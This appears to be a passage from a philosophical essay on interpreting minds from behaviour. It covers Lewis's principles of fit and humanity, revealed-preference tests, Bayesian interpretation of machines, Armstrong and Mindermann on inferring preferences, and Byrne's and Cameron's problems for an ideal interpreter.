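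The raincoat is a good test because it makes the weather irrelevant. But giving people different options usually changes their beliefs too. Elliott imagines Karl cycling along a two-lane path towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. We might check this second preference by considering what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But when he discovers that he can't, he may suppose that the other cyclist can't either, and stop, contrary to the preference we wanted to check. Elliott concludes that what Karl would do with different options is informative only if we take account of what he would learn from being given them.

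### The states before and after

Elliott distinguishes a partial version of Lewis's principle from a full one. The partial principle concerns only behaviour, so P and U fit Ann's state if they explain what she would do after any evidence. The full principle also links her state to the states before and after it. If P and U are the right interpretation of Ann on the doorstep, and a sunny forecast would put her into a new state, the right interpretation of that state must be P(·|sunny forecast) and the same U.

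Suppose that we meet Ann only after she has heard the forecast. She leaves her umbrella at home, and would do the same if she had a raincoat. Perhaps she now thinks that rain is unlikely. Or perhaps she still thinks it 80% likely but has stopped minding, so that a soaking and a dry day are both worth 10 to her and the umbrella is only a nuisance. If the raincoat is the only other thing that could happen, both readings explain everything she would do, and the partial principle allows either. The full principle rules out the change of taste, because on the doorstep getting wet was worth 0 to her and U has to stay the same. (Experimenters who study choice also have to assume that preferences stay fixed while they watch.)

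The full principle also applies in the other direction. Ann's earlier state must have an interpretation that becomes the interpretation of her present state when we add the forecast she heard. That earlier interpretation must also explain what she would have done if the forecast had been for rain. So what Ann would have chosen this morning, in circumstances that never arose, can count against an interpretation of what she believes now. Elliott describes a network of possible states in which the interpretation of each state constrains the interpretation of all the others.

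Elliott uses the network to criticise a common reading of Lewis's 1974 essay. Anandi Hattiangadi compares Lewis's rules to voters who rank the possible interpretations of Karl. Ms Charity ranks them by how well they suit the evidence Karl has received, and Ms Rationalisation by how well they explain his behaviour. Elliott objects that neither ranking takes into account how Karl would have behaved if his evidence had been different. If Ann and Cara have had the same evidence up to this morning, and both have taken their umbrellas, the two voters have no grounds for telling them apart.

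Elliott says the full principle connects a state to the ones that precede it, "if such there are", so it restricts how we may interpret a person's past without requiring her to have one. Whether her dispositions at an instant could replace that past is a further question.

### One purchase and two

Economists have a simpler test of whether someone's choices are consistent. They set beliefs aside by assuming that a buyer knows what she is buying. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey what follows from the idea that a buyer who chooses one basket of goods over a cheaper one reveals that she prefers the basket she chose.

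Suppose apples cost 2 each at a market stall and pears cost 1. A woman buys four apples and one pear for 9. One apple and four pears would have cost her only 6, so she seems to prefer the basket with more apples. A week later, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. This time she buys one apple and four pears, again for 9, although four apples and one pear would have cost 6, so she seems to prefer the basket with more pears. If she always likes more fruit, no single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases, because each time she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining 3 on extra fruit.

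The first purchase alone is consistent with her choosing the best basket she could afford. If an apple is worth twice as much to her as a pear, then every basket that costs 9 is equally good to her, and she couldn't have done better with her money. We can explain any single purchase this way, whatever the prices, by supposing that she values the goods in proportion to their prices.

Two purchases don't have to conflict. If she had bought seven apples and one pear in the second week, she would have revealed a preference for that basket over her first one. Her earlier choice would not be evidence against this preference, because the second basket would have cost 15 in the first week, more than she spent.

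With more purchases, the conflict can be harder to spot. A buyer may reveal that she prefers one basket to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some sensible set of tastes explains all of a buyer's purchases unless they contain a cycle of this kind.

Dziewulski and colleagues point out that the test depends on an assumption about what people want. Someone indifferent between all baskets could buy anything without inconsistency. We find a conflict in the woman's purchases only because we assume that she prefers more fruit to less and that her tastes did not change during the week.

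If she stands at the stall ready to make either purchase, depending on the prices, her dispositions conflict before she has bought anything. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on the week between the two purchases.

### Reading beliefs off a machine

An interpreter who can look inside a system has more evidence than its choices alone. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when we can treat a machine's internal states as beliefs. They define a machine as anything with a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule, which may involve chance, for how each input changes the state.

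An interpretation map assigns a belief to every state of the machine. The belief is a set of probabilities for something the machine can't detect directly, and it comes with a model of how that hidden thing produces the inputs. Anyone could invent such a map, so Virgo and colleagues require it to be consistent. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define consistency between successive states. The belief assigned to the machine's next state must be the belief assigned to its current state, updated by Bayes' rule on the input that arrives in between.

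One machine that Virgo and colleagues describe is a counter that goes up by one for one kind of input and down by one for the other. We can think of the first kind as heads and the second as tails, produced by one of two coins. One coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and the hidden fact is which coin is in use. Let 0 on the counter stand for a belief that the two coins are equally likely. Heads is three times as likely with the heads-heavy coin, so each head should triple the odds in its favour. Then 1 stands for odds of three to one, or 75% confidence in the heads-heavy coin, 2 stands for nine to one, or 90%, and 3 stands for about 96%. A tail should divide the odds by three, which matches the counter going down by one.

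We can't learn anything about coins from a photograph of a counter that reads 2, but the way the counter changes limits what the number can mean. For example, if 0 means 50% and 1 means 75%, 2 can't mean 60%. Lewis's full principle similarly limits how we can interpret Ann by connecting her state on the doorstep to her state after the forecast.

But the interpretation depends only on the rule for changing states, not on which changes have happened. If somebody set the counter to 2 in the factory, it has the same consistent interpretations as a counter that reached 2 by counting. The inputs could also come from a doorbell instead of coins, in which case the beliefs would be consistent but wrong. Davidson would reject such an interpretation, because his principle of charity also requires a subject to be largely right about its surroundings.

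Some machines have no interesting interpretation. Suppose any input could take a machine from any of its states to any other. Under Bayes' rule, a given belief and a given input can lead to only one new belief, provided the belief didn't rule that input out. But this machine might end up in any state, so every state has to stand for the same belief, and no input could change what the machine believed.

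The proviso matters because Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to believe after an event one was certain wouldn't happen. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states. One stands for being undecided between two hypotheses, and each of the others stands for being certain of one of them. If the machine is in a state of certainty and receives an input which that state's hypothesis excludes, it can go into any state without breaking the rule. So a wild reaction to a surprise isn't always a reason for an interpreter to give up her interpretation.

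A machine can also have more than one consistent interpretation. Another of their machines keeps separate counts of heads and tails. We can interpret it as estimating the bias of a single coin that could have any bias. After 30 heads and 28 tails, it would give heads a probability of about 52% on the next toss. But we can also take the difference between its counts and interpret that as we did the simple counter. The difference is 2, so on this interpretation the machine is 90% sure that it has the heads-heavy coin and gives heads a probability of 70%. Both interpretations remain consistent however the coin lands from then on. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the machine's own workings can't determine which is correct. They leave open whether a wider investigation could, for instance by finding out what the designer intended or what evolution selected for, both of which are facts about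 the machine's past.

These machines only take in information. Biehl and Virgo extend the approach to goals by also requiring a machine to do whatever is best according to the beliefs and goals in the interpretation. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with a different idea of what it is for a system to contain a model.

### Rivals that fit every disposition

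We can test whether more observation would settle which interpretation is right by giving the interpreter all possible behavioural evidence. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would behave given any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. The theorist looks for every combination of goals and beliefs that would make this behaviour optimal.

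At least one combination of beliefs and goals always makes a system's behaviour optimal. If chance plays no part in the behaviour, there is also a combination under which no other behaviour would be as good. We can suppose that the system believes it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal. The same reasoning lets us treat Dennett's lectern as a believer. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no equivalent of Dennett's requirement that an interpretation yield useful predictions, so it can't identify which of the permitted interpretations are worth having.

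One of their examples shows how knowing an agent's past can affect which interpretation an interpreter favours. An agent wants to succeed at least once. If it succeeds on its first turn, it enters situation X, where action A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters situation Y, where only action B would bring success. It can't tell which situation it is in, but it enters X nine times out of ten. The best choice is still B, because a second success would add nothing. An interpreter who saw only the second turn might conclude that the agent was certain it was in Y, while one who had also seen the first might conclude that it thought X much more likely but had nothing left to gain there. Both interpretations fit everything the agent would do from then on.

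Rivals can also be less contrived. Suppose Ann's neighbour Dora puts the odds of rain at 2 to 1 (about 67%), compared with Ann's 4 to 1 (80%), but everything that happens in the rain matters twice as much to Dora as it does to Ann. The halved odds and doubled stakes cancel out, so Dora takes her umbrella exactly when Ann would, with or without a raincoat. This remains true after a sunny forecast, which divides both women's odds by 76. Offering them bets on the weather wouldn't separate them, because money that Dora wins on a wet day also counts double. Asking them how likely rain is would help only if we already knew what they meant by their answers.

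Both interpretations satisfy Lewis's full principle, since each woman updates her beliefs correctly and keeps the same values. A woman with all of Ann's dispositions to choose therefore also has all of Dora's. If she is 80% sure of rain rather than 67%, something other than those dispositions must make this true. Watching her for another year would not help an interpreter tell which figure is correct.

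### Lewis's principles of humanity

Lewis expected many interpretations to satisfy the principles of fit, so he added what he called principles of humanity. These favour interpretations that give a person attitudes we would find "reasonable for one who has lived the life that she has lived". Elliott finds three kinds of limit in Lewis's writings.

Some of Lewis's limits on interpretation apply to basic desires. People have very different tastes, but Lewis thought that a basic desire for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Other limits apply to what a person finds plausible before she has any evidence. These would count against interpreting a system as believing that the slightest change in its behaviour would be fatal. The remaining limits apply to what beliefs and desires can be about. Philosophers call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain date,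 or if it is blue and nobody has examined it by then. Lewis's rule counts against interpreting anyone as expecting unexamined emeralds to be grue.

The principles of humanity also favour Ann's interpretation over Dora's, because we don't expect everything to matter twice as much to people when it rains. Elliott says such principles mainly break ties, and compares them to the choice of a unit and a zero point for a temperature scale. Davidson made a similar comparison and treated the choice as harmless. For Lewis, however, the principles of humanity are part of the everyday psychology that defines belief and desire, so they help determine which interpretation is correct.

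Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains why interpretation would be too easy without limits on what thoughts and words can be about. He discusses Hilary Putnam's argument that if a word such as "rabbit" may stand for any collection of things, then any consistent theory can be given an interpretation that makes it true. Lewis replied that words have to stand for reasonably natural properties. Putnam objected that this requirement is just more theory, and that we could reinterpret the word "natural" as well. But Lewis's requirement applies to the interpretation itself, which must assign natural properties to the speaker's words whether or not she has ever thought about naturalness. Stalnaker finds this answer persuasive, although he doubts that Lewis's account as a whole gives the right contents for our thoughts.

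The principles of humanity may make the past relevant to interpretation again. If what is reasonable for Ann depends on the life she has lived, an interpreter may need to know about that life even after learning everything she would do.

### When the subject may be irrational

The problem becomes worse if the interpreter can't assume that people choose well by their own standards, as Ann and Dora do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, encountered it in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Most such programs model people as pursuing their goals rationally, apart from some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a program that treats those mistakes as intended will be wrong about what they want.

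Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her good sense and biases. They assume that a program is given her policy, π, which is what she would do in every situation, and must find a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

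They prove that any reward function fits the observed behaviour, given a suitable planner. Ann's goal could be to own as many stamps as possible, for example, if her planner ignores goals and always produces the behaviour we observe. On this interpretation, Ann wants stamps, and carrying an umbrella when she expects rain is a failure to pursue them. Further observation can't refute this, because the program already has complete information about what she would do.

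Preferring a simpler explanation to this ridiculous one could still leave us with an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and they show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, Ann wants nothing, and her planner just generates her behaviour. In another, she always wants only to do what she is about to do, and she does whatever scores highest. In a third, she always wants to avoid what she is about to do, and she does whatever scores lowest. Each of these requires little more than a description of her behaviour. Any other explanation must contain at least that much information, since we can calculate her behaviour from it.

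We can't even tell whether Ann likes to be dry by choosing the simplest explanation. We can reverse all her values, so that staying dry is worth −10 and carrying an umbrella is worth 2, and assume that she always picks the worst option. On the doorstep, taking the umbrella is worth −8 and leaving it is worth −2, so she takes it. After the sunny forecast, taking it is still worth −8 but leaving it is worth −9.5, so she leaves it. This explanation fits her choices as well as the original does, and the two extra minus signs add almost nothing to its length.

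These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account of Ann took a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. They conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones. In support, they mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. It would also have to specify what counts as a bias, and judgments about that vary between cultures and even within one person on different occasions.

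The uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to act on another person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how much someone can lose by pursuing the wrong goal. If nothing is known about the true reward function, every course of action loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would under some reward function that could be the true one.

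Lewis's model excludes the Ann who always picks the worst option, because P and U have to make her choice at least as good as any alternative. It can exclude her only because Lewis assumes from the start that people are near enough rational. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding similar assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The program can't learn these from observation alone, and they argue that people can't either. We often agree about what somebody wants and when they are being foolish, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions we did not get from watching one another.

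## What an ideal interpreter would have to know

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their program complete information about what Ann would do. No human observer has that, and interpretationists have not always made it clear whether their ideal interpreter does. In 1998 Byrne forced the issue by turning their view into a formula:

x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would attribute to x the belief that p.

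The formula applies even when nobody is interpreting x. Byrne takes interpretationists to hold that we can know the formula is true just by thinking about what belief is. He compares it with the idea that a state of affairs is morally good if and only if a perfectly impartial observer would judge it good. On his reading, x has a belief exactly when the interpreter would attribute it to x, but the interpreter's verdict doesn't produce the belief.

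A "suitably informed" interpreter, like Davidson's "fully informed" one, can't start out knowing what the subject believes. Byrne leaves time out of the formula and asks readers to assume that the subject has the belief during some period. But the interpreter's information also covers a period, and the formula allows that period to be anything from an instant to a lifetime.

Byrne thinks that Dennett and Davidson have quite different ideal interpreters in mind. Dennett's, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, works out what someone thinks by following the same unspoken rules as the rest of us, but she never misapplies them and her attention never wanders. She has access to anything ordinary people would count as evidence, including sweat, a blink or a reddening ear. Byrne imagines hidden cameras filming the subject from every angle while the interpreter watches the footage at home. She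 has to see the subject because our everyday skill works on people we perceive. Similarly, someone with excellent taste in paintings couldn't tell whether a canvas was beautiful from a written description of its patches of colour.

Davidson's Radical Interpreter kept the diary about Kurt, and she works only from dry notes of that kind. Byrne allows the notes to include which sentences Kurt holds true, though he suspects they shouldn't, since holding a sentence true is already an attitude. If the notes include everything she needs, she can read them in a laboratory without ever meeting Kurt.

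### A rabbit in the long grass

Byrne's most important objection, which he calls the problem of actuality, concerns a man walking alone through a forest. The man is thinking about Quine's book *Word and Object* when he glimpses a rabbit sitting motionless in tall grass and thinks "Lo, a rabbit". He has seen plenty of rabbits, so he gives no sign of having noticed this one. By the end of the walk he has completely forgotten it, and he may sincerely tell people that he didn't see any.

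When he saw the rabbit, he believed that there was one ahead, but he behaved just as he would have if he had not seen it. The Homely Interpreter could watch a film of his whole life without finding any behaviour that showed he had the belief. At best she would be undecided, and at worst she would accept his later denial, in which case the formula implies that he never had the belief.

Looking inside the man's head might not help the interpreter. Suppose the interpreter knows that an image of a rabbit fell on the man's retina, and even that a little bulb labelled "rabbit" lit up in his brain. Byrne argues that even if the bulb is in fact a perfect sign of the belief, we couldn't know, just by thinking about belief, that the interpreter could tell from it what the man believed. If we defined the belief as the lighting of the bulb, we would no longer need an interpreter.

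We are confident that the walker had the belief partly because it could have affected what he did. Byrne supposes that the walker likes to be helpful and dislikes rabbits, so he would have reported the sighting if he had met a rabbit hunter a moment later. The interpreter therefore has to know what he would have done as well as what he did. With the woman in the photograph, a few more seconds of film would probably have been enough. With the walker, the interpreter already has all the film there will ever be, but she still doesn't know what he would have done in a meeting that never took place.

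We could give the interpreter a vast stock of facts about what the walker would have done in other circumstances. Byrne objects that these facts couldn't mention beliefs, since it is often harder to tell what someone would have believed than what he does believe. Even if they described only movements and sounds, nobody could gather them by watching. Someone using Dennett's strategy doesn't have them, and neither does an anthropologist visiting a strange tribe. Byrne could not find a clear argument for interpretationism in Dennett or Davidson, but he assumes that any such argument would start from an idealised version of either the strategy's user or the anthropologist. An interpreter who knew these facts would not be an idealised version of either.

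Interpretationists could retreat to a weaker claim, on which the ideal interpreter may miss some beliefs but never attributes one wrongly. Byrne replies with the example of a man who looks at a cup on a table in good light, says that there is a cup there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He may still not believe that there is a cup, because he might think that somebody is tricking him with an illusion and want to hide that he has noticed. This hypothesis is wild, but the interpreter again cannot rule it out without knowing what he would have done in other circumstances, so she can be certain of very little if she knows only what he does.

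An even weaker claim is that the interpreter can't be wrong in judging that someone has a mind, whatever the person believes. Byrne thinks a convincing counterexample would be hard to find, but he suspects that the claim appeals to us only because other people so obviously have minds.

A further problem is that the subject may not talk much. Byrne points out that even if an interpreter can learn any language by observing some speaker of it, she may not be able to learn it from such a subject. This matters for data-scant systems, because one member of a community may supply hardly any evidence about what its words mean, even when the community as a whole supplies plenty.

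Byrne ends by quoting Dr Watson's reaction to an article by Sherlock Holmes. Holmes claimed to read a man's innermost thoughts from "a twitch of a muscle or a glance of an eye", which is something close to a snapshot. Watson thought this far-fetched, and Byrne thinks the claim is exaggerated even when the interpreter has a lifetime of film.

### Evidence from situations that never arose

Cameron agrees with Byrne that what people would have done matters, but denies that the interpreter has to know it in advance. On her account, a person is interpretable as having a thought if there is enough evidence of it in the actual situation, or would be in at least one suitable situation that never came about. An interpreter in that situation would observe the evidence. Similarly, a letter in a locked drawer is legible because anyone who opened the drawer could read it, even if nobody knows what it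 says while the drawer is shut.

Cameron's account needs only one possible meeting between the walker and a rabbit hunter. An ordinary person who came along with the hunter would hear about the rabbit and attribute the belief to the walker. She would not need to know what the walker would have done if he had met a botanist instead.

Cameron rejects two stricter views. Requiring that somebody actually interpret every thought would be hopeless. Imagining an interpreter who is present would not be enough, because a person sitting beside a sleeper learns nothing about his dream unless we also imagine the sleeper waking up.

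She also asks whether a real interpreter could learn what someone would do by watching him for long enough. Someone who knows Seb well may be sure that he would buy an ice cream on a hot day if he saw a van, even when no van is in sight. But people are not predictable enough for this to work in general. Many thoughts have no precedent in a person's past behavior and never show up in what he does later.

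Much depends on which situations count as suitable. Suppose a sleeper acquired a perfect memory and, three weeks later, told an interpreter what she had been dreaming at 3:27 that night. Cameron says this would not show that the dream was interpretable, because it changes the sleeper too much. Another of her examples is Rob, who wants a Mars bar during a logic seminar, tells nobody and forgets about it. If Tim had passed him a note asking what he was thinking, Rob would have written back that he wanted a Mars bar. But we can also imagine a Rob who answers that he wants pizza, and we need some way to exclude him. Requiring Rob to have the same thought in both situations would be circular for anyone who hopes to define thoughts by their interpretability. Cameron suggests that we could instead hold Rob's physical condition fixed until he answers the note. The interpreter doesn't need to know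 what that condition is.

This comes close to saying that Rob's thought depends on what his condition at that moment would have led him to do. But Cameron doesn't conclude that a moment is enough. She says that a "situation" includes the subject's surroundings and actions over a period of time, because interpreters draw on so much information. The walker's words to the hunter would be evidence about a rabbit only to someone who understood English. In another of her examples, human explorers land on a planet where the inhabitants make some noises, spread their arms and show their teeth. This might be a welcome, a warning or part of a long-planned religious ceremony. Seeing the same behaviour in a suitable possible situation wouldn't help an interpreter who saw nothing else.

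Deception is harder for Cameron's account, because the actual evidence can support the wrong interpretation. In one example, Alex lies to you, saying that she bought the last round of drinks and that it is your turn. She has a poor memory and no record of dishonesty, and she soon forgets the lie, so everything she ever does suggests an honest mistake. Cameron replies that Alex might have confessed, boasted to a friend or started a diary that evening, and that she would have been sincere in those situations. But sincerity is itself a state of mind, so an account that appeals to it can explain how thought and interpretation are related, though it can't define thought in non-mental terms.

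### Believers whom watching would change

In the examples so far, the interpreter's presence doesn't affect what the subject thinks, but Byrne also describes believers for whom it would. One emits rays that confuse any Homely Interpreter who comes near. Asking what he would believe without the rays doesn't help, because by a law of his world certain beliefs produce them, so without the rays he would have different beliefs. Another has extremely sharp senses and believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is watching him. However discreet the interpreter was, he would notice her and change his mind, so no Homely Interpreter could discover this belief.

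If we rewrote the formula to concern only what a subject would believe with an interpreter present, it would no longer cover anyone who is alone, and the interpreter near the rays would still get things wrong. Neither believer is a problem for Davidson's interpreter, because she can stay in her laboratory.

An everyday version of this problem is Cameron's cyclist, who can't remember everything she thought about on a long ride. A companion who kept asking would have found out, but the conversation would have changed what she went on to think about. Questioning might have revealed any one of her thoughts, but no real interpreter could have discovered them all.

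The same may be true of a person's thoughts at a single moment. Cameron describes a man who wakes from a dream about an aquarium. In the dream, an ugly grey fish was swimming to his left and five small colourful ones to his right. His niece was behind him, some boys were shouting, and he was worrying about how the aquarium had acquired its beluga whales. If the interpreter asks about the colours of the fish first, he may forget the shouting before she gets to it, and if she starts with his worry, he may forget the colours. The rest of the evidence disappears while she asks her questions, so one person's answers would never give a complete account of the moment before he woke.

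Cameron accepts that a complete account might have to combine what different interpreters would learn in different possible situations. This seems to conflict with holism. She answers that an interpreter needs to know only enough of the other thoughts to attribute one. Two thoughts that could never be discovered together, and neither of which made sense without the other, would be a counterexample. Cameron hasn't been able to think of one, but admits she has no proof that there are none.

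Dreams also raise the question of when a thought occurs. Norman Malcolm argued that a dream has no precise date, because our evidence for it is the report someone gives on waking. Cameron replies that, at a particular time, the sleeper becomes disposed to give the report if woken. This disposition dates the dream. An interpreter who wakes the sleeper can't tell how long he has had the disposition, but one who could observe dispositions directly wouldn't need to wake him.

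### Every disposition at one instant

Suppose the ideal interpreter has what Byrne thought she couldn't have, a list of everything the walker would do, in every possible circumstance, from the instant just after he sees the rabbit. The list describes only his movements and sounds. If he met a hunter, he would point back at the grass and say "There's a rabbit over there". If he met a botanist, he would talk about ferns. Would she still need to watch him?

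There is a good case that the interpreter doesn't need the films if she has the list. She would learn nothing new from the film of his later life, because the list already covers whatever circumstances he will meet. The film of his earlier life would have helped her judge what he was like when he saw the rabbit, but she can learn that from the list too. In Cameron's account of ordinary interpretation, a boy throws a ball at someone near a basketball court, and the interpreter wants to know whether he is inviting her to play or trying to annoy her. She finds out whether he has played before, what his father thinks of the game and how much he cares about his popularity. With a list, she could instead look up what he would do if she threw the ball back, and whether he would do the same if his friends weren't watching.

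Slors (2017), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, supports this case. He argues that saying that John believes Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands commits us to claims about what John would do in a range of situations, such as answering "Amsterdam" if asked for the capital. This applies even when we explain something that has already happened. "He did it out of jealousy" means that his actions came from a state that would have led to certain behaviour in certain circumstances. For Slors, whether he would have behaved in those ways is a fact that doesn't depend on any interpreter, although we may never find out. If having an attitude involves nothing else, an interpreter with the list has everything she needs.

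The interpreter does need a list made for the right moment. A list made at the end of the walk would not mention the rabbit, because by then the walker has forgotten it and would tell the hunter nothing. To follow his thoughts through the afternoon, she would need a new list for every moment, though each could still be enough for what he believed at that moment.

However, the list might not determine which rabbit the walker's belief is about. Suppose that the rabbit slips away as soon as the walker has passed, and an exactly similar one sits down in the same spot. If the hunter arrived then, the walker would point to the second rabbit and say "That one", just as he would if he had seen only the second. But his belief seems to be about the first rabbit, because that is the one he saw. The interpreter might be able to work out which rabbit he saw from the position of every particle in the forest.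 She would then be inferring the past from the present, and his belief would still be about the first rabbit because of what happened in the past.

This reply leaves much of the case intact, because the walker also has the simpler belief that there is a rabbit in the grass, and the list may well settle that. To show that all content depends on the past, a philosopher would have to argue that nobody could think about rabbits at all without the right history. Davidson's discussion of Swampman is the best-known attempt. He also argued that what our words mean depends on actual dealings with other people. He thought a child's word "table" refers to tables because tables are the common cause of the child's responses and ours. If a creature were entirely on its own, he argued, nothing would settle whether it was responding to a table or to something on its skin.

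Byrne finds this extraordinary. As he understands the argument, if nobody ever overheard him saying "chair", the question of what he meant by it would have no answer. Davidson could reply that someone listening would have understood him. But then possible listeners would be enough, which the argument was supposed to rule out. Cameron reads Davidson more mildly, as requiring only that other people interpret each person at some time in her life. Even on that reading, a list of her dispositions would not be enough, because other people must actually have interpreted her.

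Lewis gives another reason to look beyond the list. His principles of humanity favour attitudes that are reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life. He needed them for cases like Ann and Dora, who would make all the same choices, because a subject's life can help to decide between interpretations that her choices leave open. Suppose that Dora once lost her home in a flood, whereas rain has never harmed Ann. It is then reasonable to think that what happens in the rain matters twice as much to Dora, and that she considers rain a little less likely than Ann does.

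But much of Dora's life would show up on a full list, since she would describe the flood to anyone who asked. Her past makes a separate difference only if the list is misleading. If Dora sincerely remembered a flood that never happened, Lewis's wording suggests that we should ask what is reasonable given the life she has really lived. One could object that what is reasonable for her to care about depends on what she remembers. Slors would find it hard to allow any difference between two women who would do and say exactly the same things. Lewis did not have to rely on the list alone, because his facts about Karl include Karl's history and, as Cameron notes, the histories of others like him. Cameron worries that someone who knew so much might see our minds very differently from the way we do, which would cast doubt on what we ordinarily know about one another.

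A different reply is that the list already describes behaviour that takes time. The walker is disposed to change his mind if he goes closer and finds that what he took for a rabbit is a stone. Nobody could describe that disposition without mentioning a sequence in which he walks, looks and then thinks again. The same is true of Ann's readiness to lower her estimate of the chance of rain when she hears a forecast, and then to leave her umbrella at home. So the interpreter who reads the list is still studying patterns of behaviour that take time, even though she isn't watching them happen.

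That is correct, but it concerns what the walker is disposed to do. He can be ready to change his mind without having started to, just as Ryle's sugar is soluble before it touches water.

A more awkward question is what "at an instant" includes. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, and nobody could predict the ball's path from its position alone. Physicists therefore include its speed and direction in its state at that instant. But we usually define speed at an instant by where the ball is just before and just after. The currents in the walker's brain are also changing at some rate, and what he would do next depends on that rate. So a list for one instant may depend on a very short stretch of time around it, though one much shorter than the days Kurt's interpreter spent on her diary.

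### Doing without an ideal interpreter

All of this assumes that interpretationists need an ideal interpreter. Curry (2021) argues in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* that they don't. He is answering a dilemma that Krzysztof Poslajko drew from Byrne's paper: if beliefs depend on what an ideal interpreter would say, they have little to do with how people actually interpret one another, but if they depend on what ordinary people say, ordinary people can't be wrong about them.

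In Curry's example, George pretends to be a moral vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him condemn factory farming, sees him turn down meat several times and concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. She is mistaken by her own standards, because her idea of someone with that belief is of a person who would go without burgers even when nobody is looking, and George would not. For Curry, a person has a belief if he fits an actual interpreter's model of someone who has it, whether or not she judges this correctly.

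These models consist of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways, so someone could presumably fit a model at a single instant. But Curry thinks the details of people's models vary between cultures and perhaps between individuals. If someone's model of love required a history of constancy, then by that model nobody could love for only a second.

Poslajko replied that dispositions could determine what a person believes without any interpreter. Curry (2023) answers in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that something has to determine which of a person's dispositions make up one belief rather than another. Curry argues that without people's models, we would have to look for this beneath the surface, for example in the mind's inner workings.

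Ball (2022), in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, keeps the interpreter but removes the limits on her evidence. People can't see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but it would be absurd to deny for that reason that bees perceive ultraviolet colours, so an interpreter of bees should be able to use optics. Once we allow her one scientific theory, Ball sees no principled reason to exclude any other fact. She has to explain behaviour that people can observe, but she may use anything that helps to explain it. She could then use both the walker's past and the condition of his brain, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether her evidence should cover a second or a lifetime.

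Ball also argues that the interpreter's own interests shouldn't affect the result. If we interpret a lion, we should be guided by what matters to the lion. The interpreter is still someone who cares about truth and is trying to make sense of another point of view, and Ball doubts that we could replace this kind of inquiry with physics. But it is a fact about the method. It doesn't follow that the lion's wanting to eat involves anyone besides the lion and its surroundings. Byrne could accept most of this, since his target was the claim that we can know by reflection alone that an interpreter would always succeed. (Ball sets out to clarify interpretationism and doesn't endorse it.)

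The philosopher Bruno Mölder bases his account on the way people actually attribute attitudes. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and "Canonical" Ascriptions*, quotes the main definitions from Mölder's book *Mind Ascribed* (2010). On Mölder's account, a person has a mental state if someone could "canonically" ascribe it to her. An ascription is canonical if it fits the evidence nearly as well as possible and nobody would have to revise it later. Mölder allows four kinds of evidence: the person's other mental states, her behaviour, the surroundings that affect her, and her personal background. The background includes her history as well as her dispositions, so an interpreter who had only the list of the walker's dispositions would lack some of the evidence Mölder considers relevant.

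Mölder rejects the ideal interpreter because no ordinary person could be one. He argues that if the ideal interpreter's ascriptions were the only canonical ones, we would always be wrong about other people's minds and even about our own. Jackman replies that this doesn't follow, because an ordinary observer who says that the walker has seen a rabbit is right if the ideal interpreter would say the same, even if the observer's reasons are much worse. Similarly, some followers of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that a statement is true if people would believe it at the end of all inquiry, but they did not conclude that everything we believe today is false.

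Slors criticises Mölder from the other side. Mölder holds that interpreters uncover a pattern rather than merely project it, but that nobody could fully describe this pattern without mentioning interpretation. Slors thinks this suggests that talk of beliefs has meaning beyond the ways we use it. Critics could then say that we only pretend people have beliefs, as if we were referring to inner states that don't exist. To avoid this, Slors proposes that such talk means no more than what it implies a person would do. Mölder generally avoids calling his position realist or anti-realist because readers attach so many different commitments to those labels.

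Jackman agrees with Mölder that we should give up the ideal interpreter, but for a different reason. There may be no single best way to weigh all the evidence about a person, because nobody can write down a complete set of rules for being rational. If so, there is no definite answer to what an ideal interpreter would say. Some of Peirce's later defenders stopped talking about the end of inquiry and said that a belief is true if people would go on holding it however much more they investigated. Jackman thinks Mölder's account has the same advantage, because it depends only on whether an ascription would survive further improvements in our evidence and reasoning.

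An ascription can survive in this way only if interpreters have time to look for mistakes, but the subject need not hold the belief for all that time. People could investigate the walker's belief about the rabbit for years, though he held it for only a few minutes.

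## Thought experiments: Swampman, Boltzmann brains and lookup tables

The walker who glimpsed a rabbit in the grass had known about rabbits since childhood. To test whether his belief depended on those years, we would need someone exactly like him who had never lived through them. Nobody can make such a person, but philosophers can imagine one and ask what he would believe.

### Swampman

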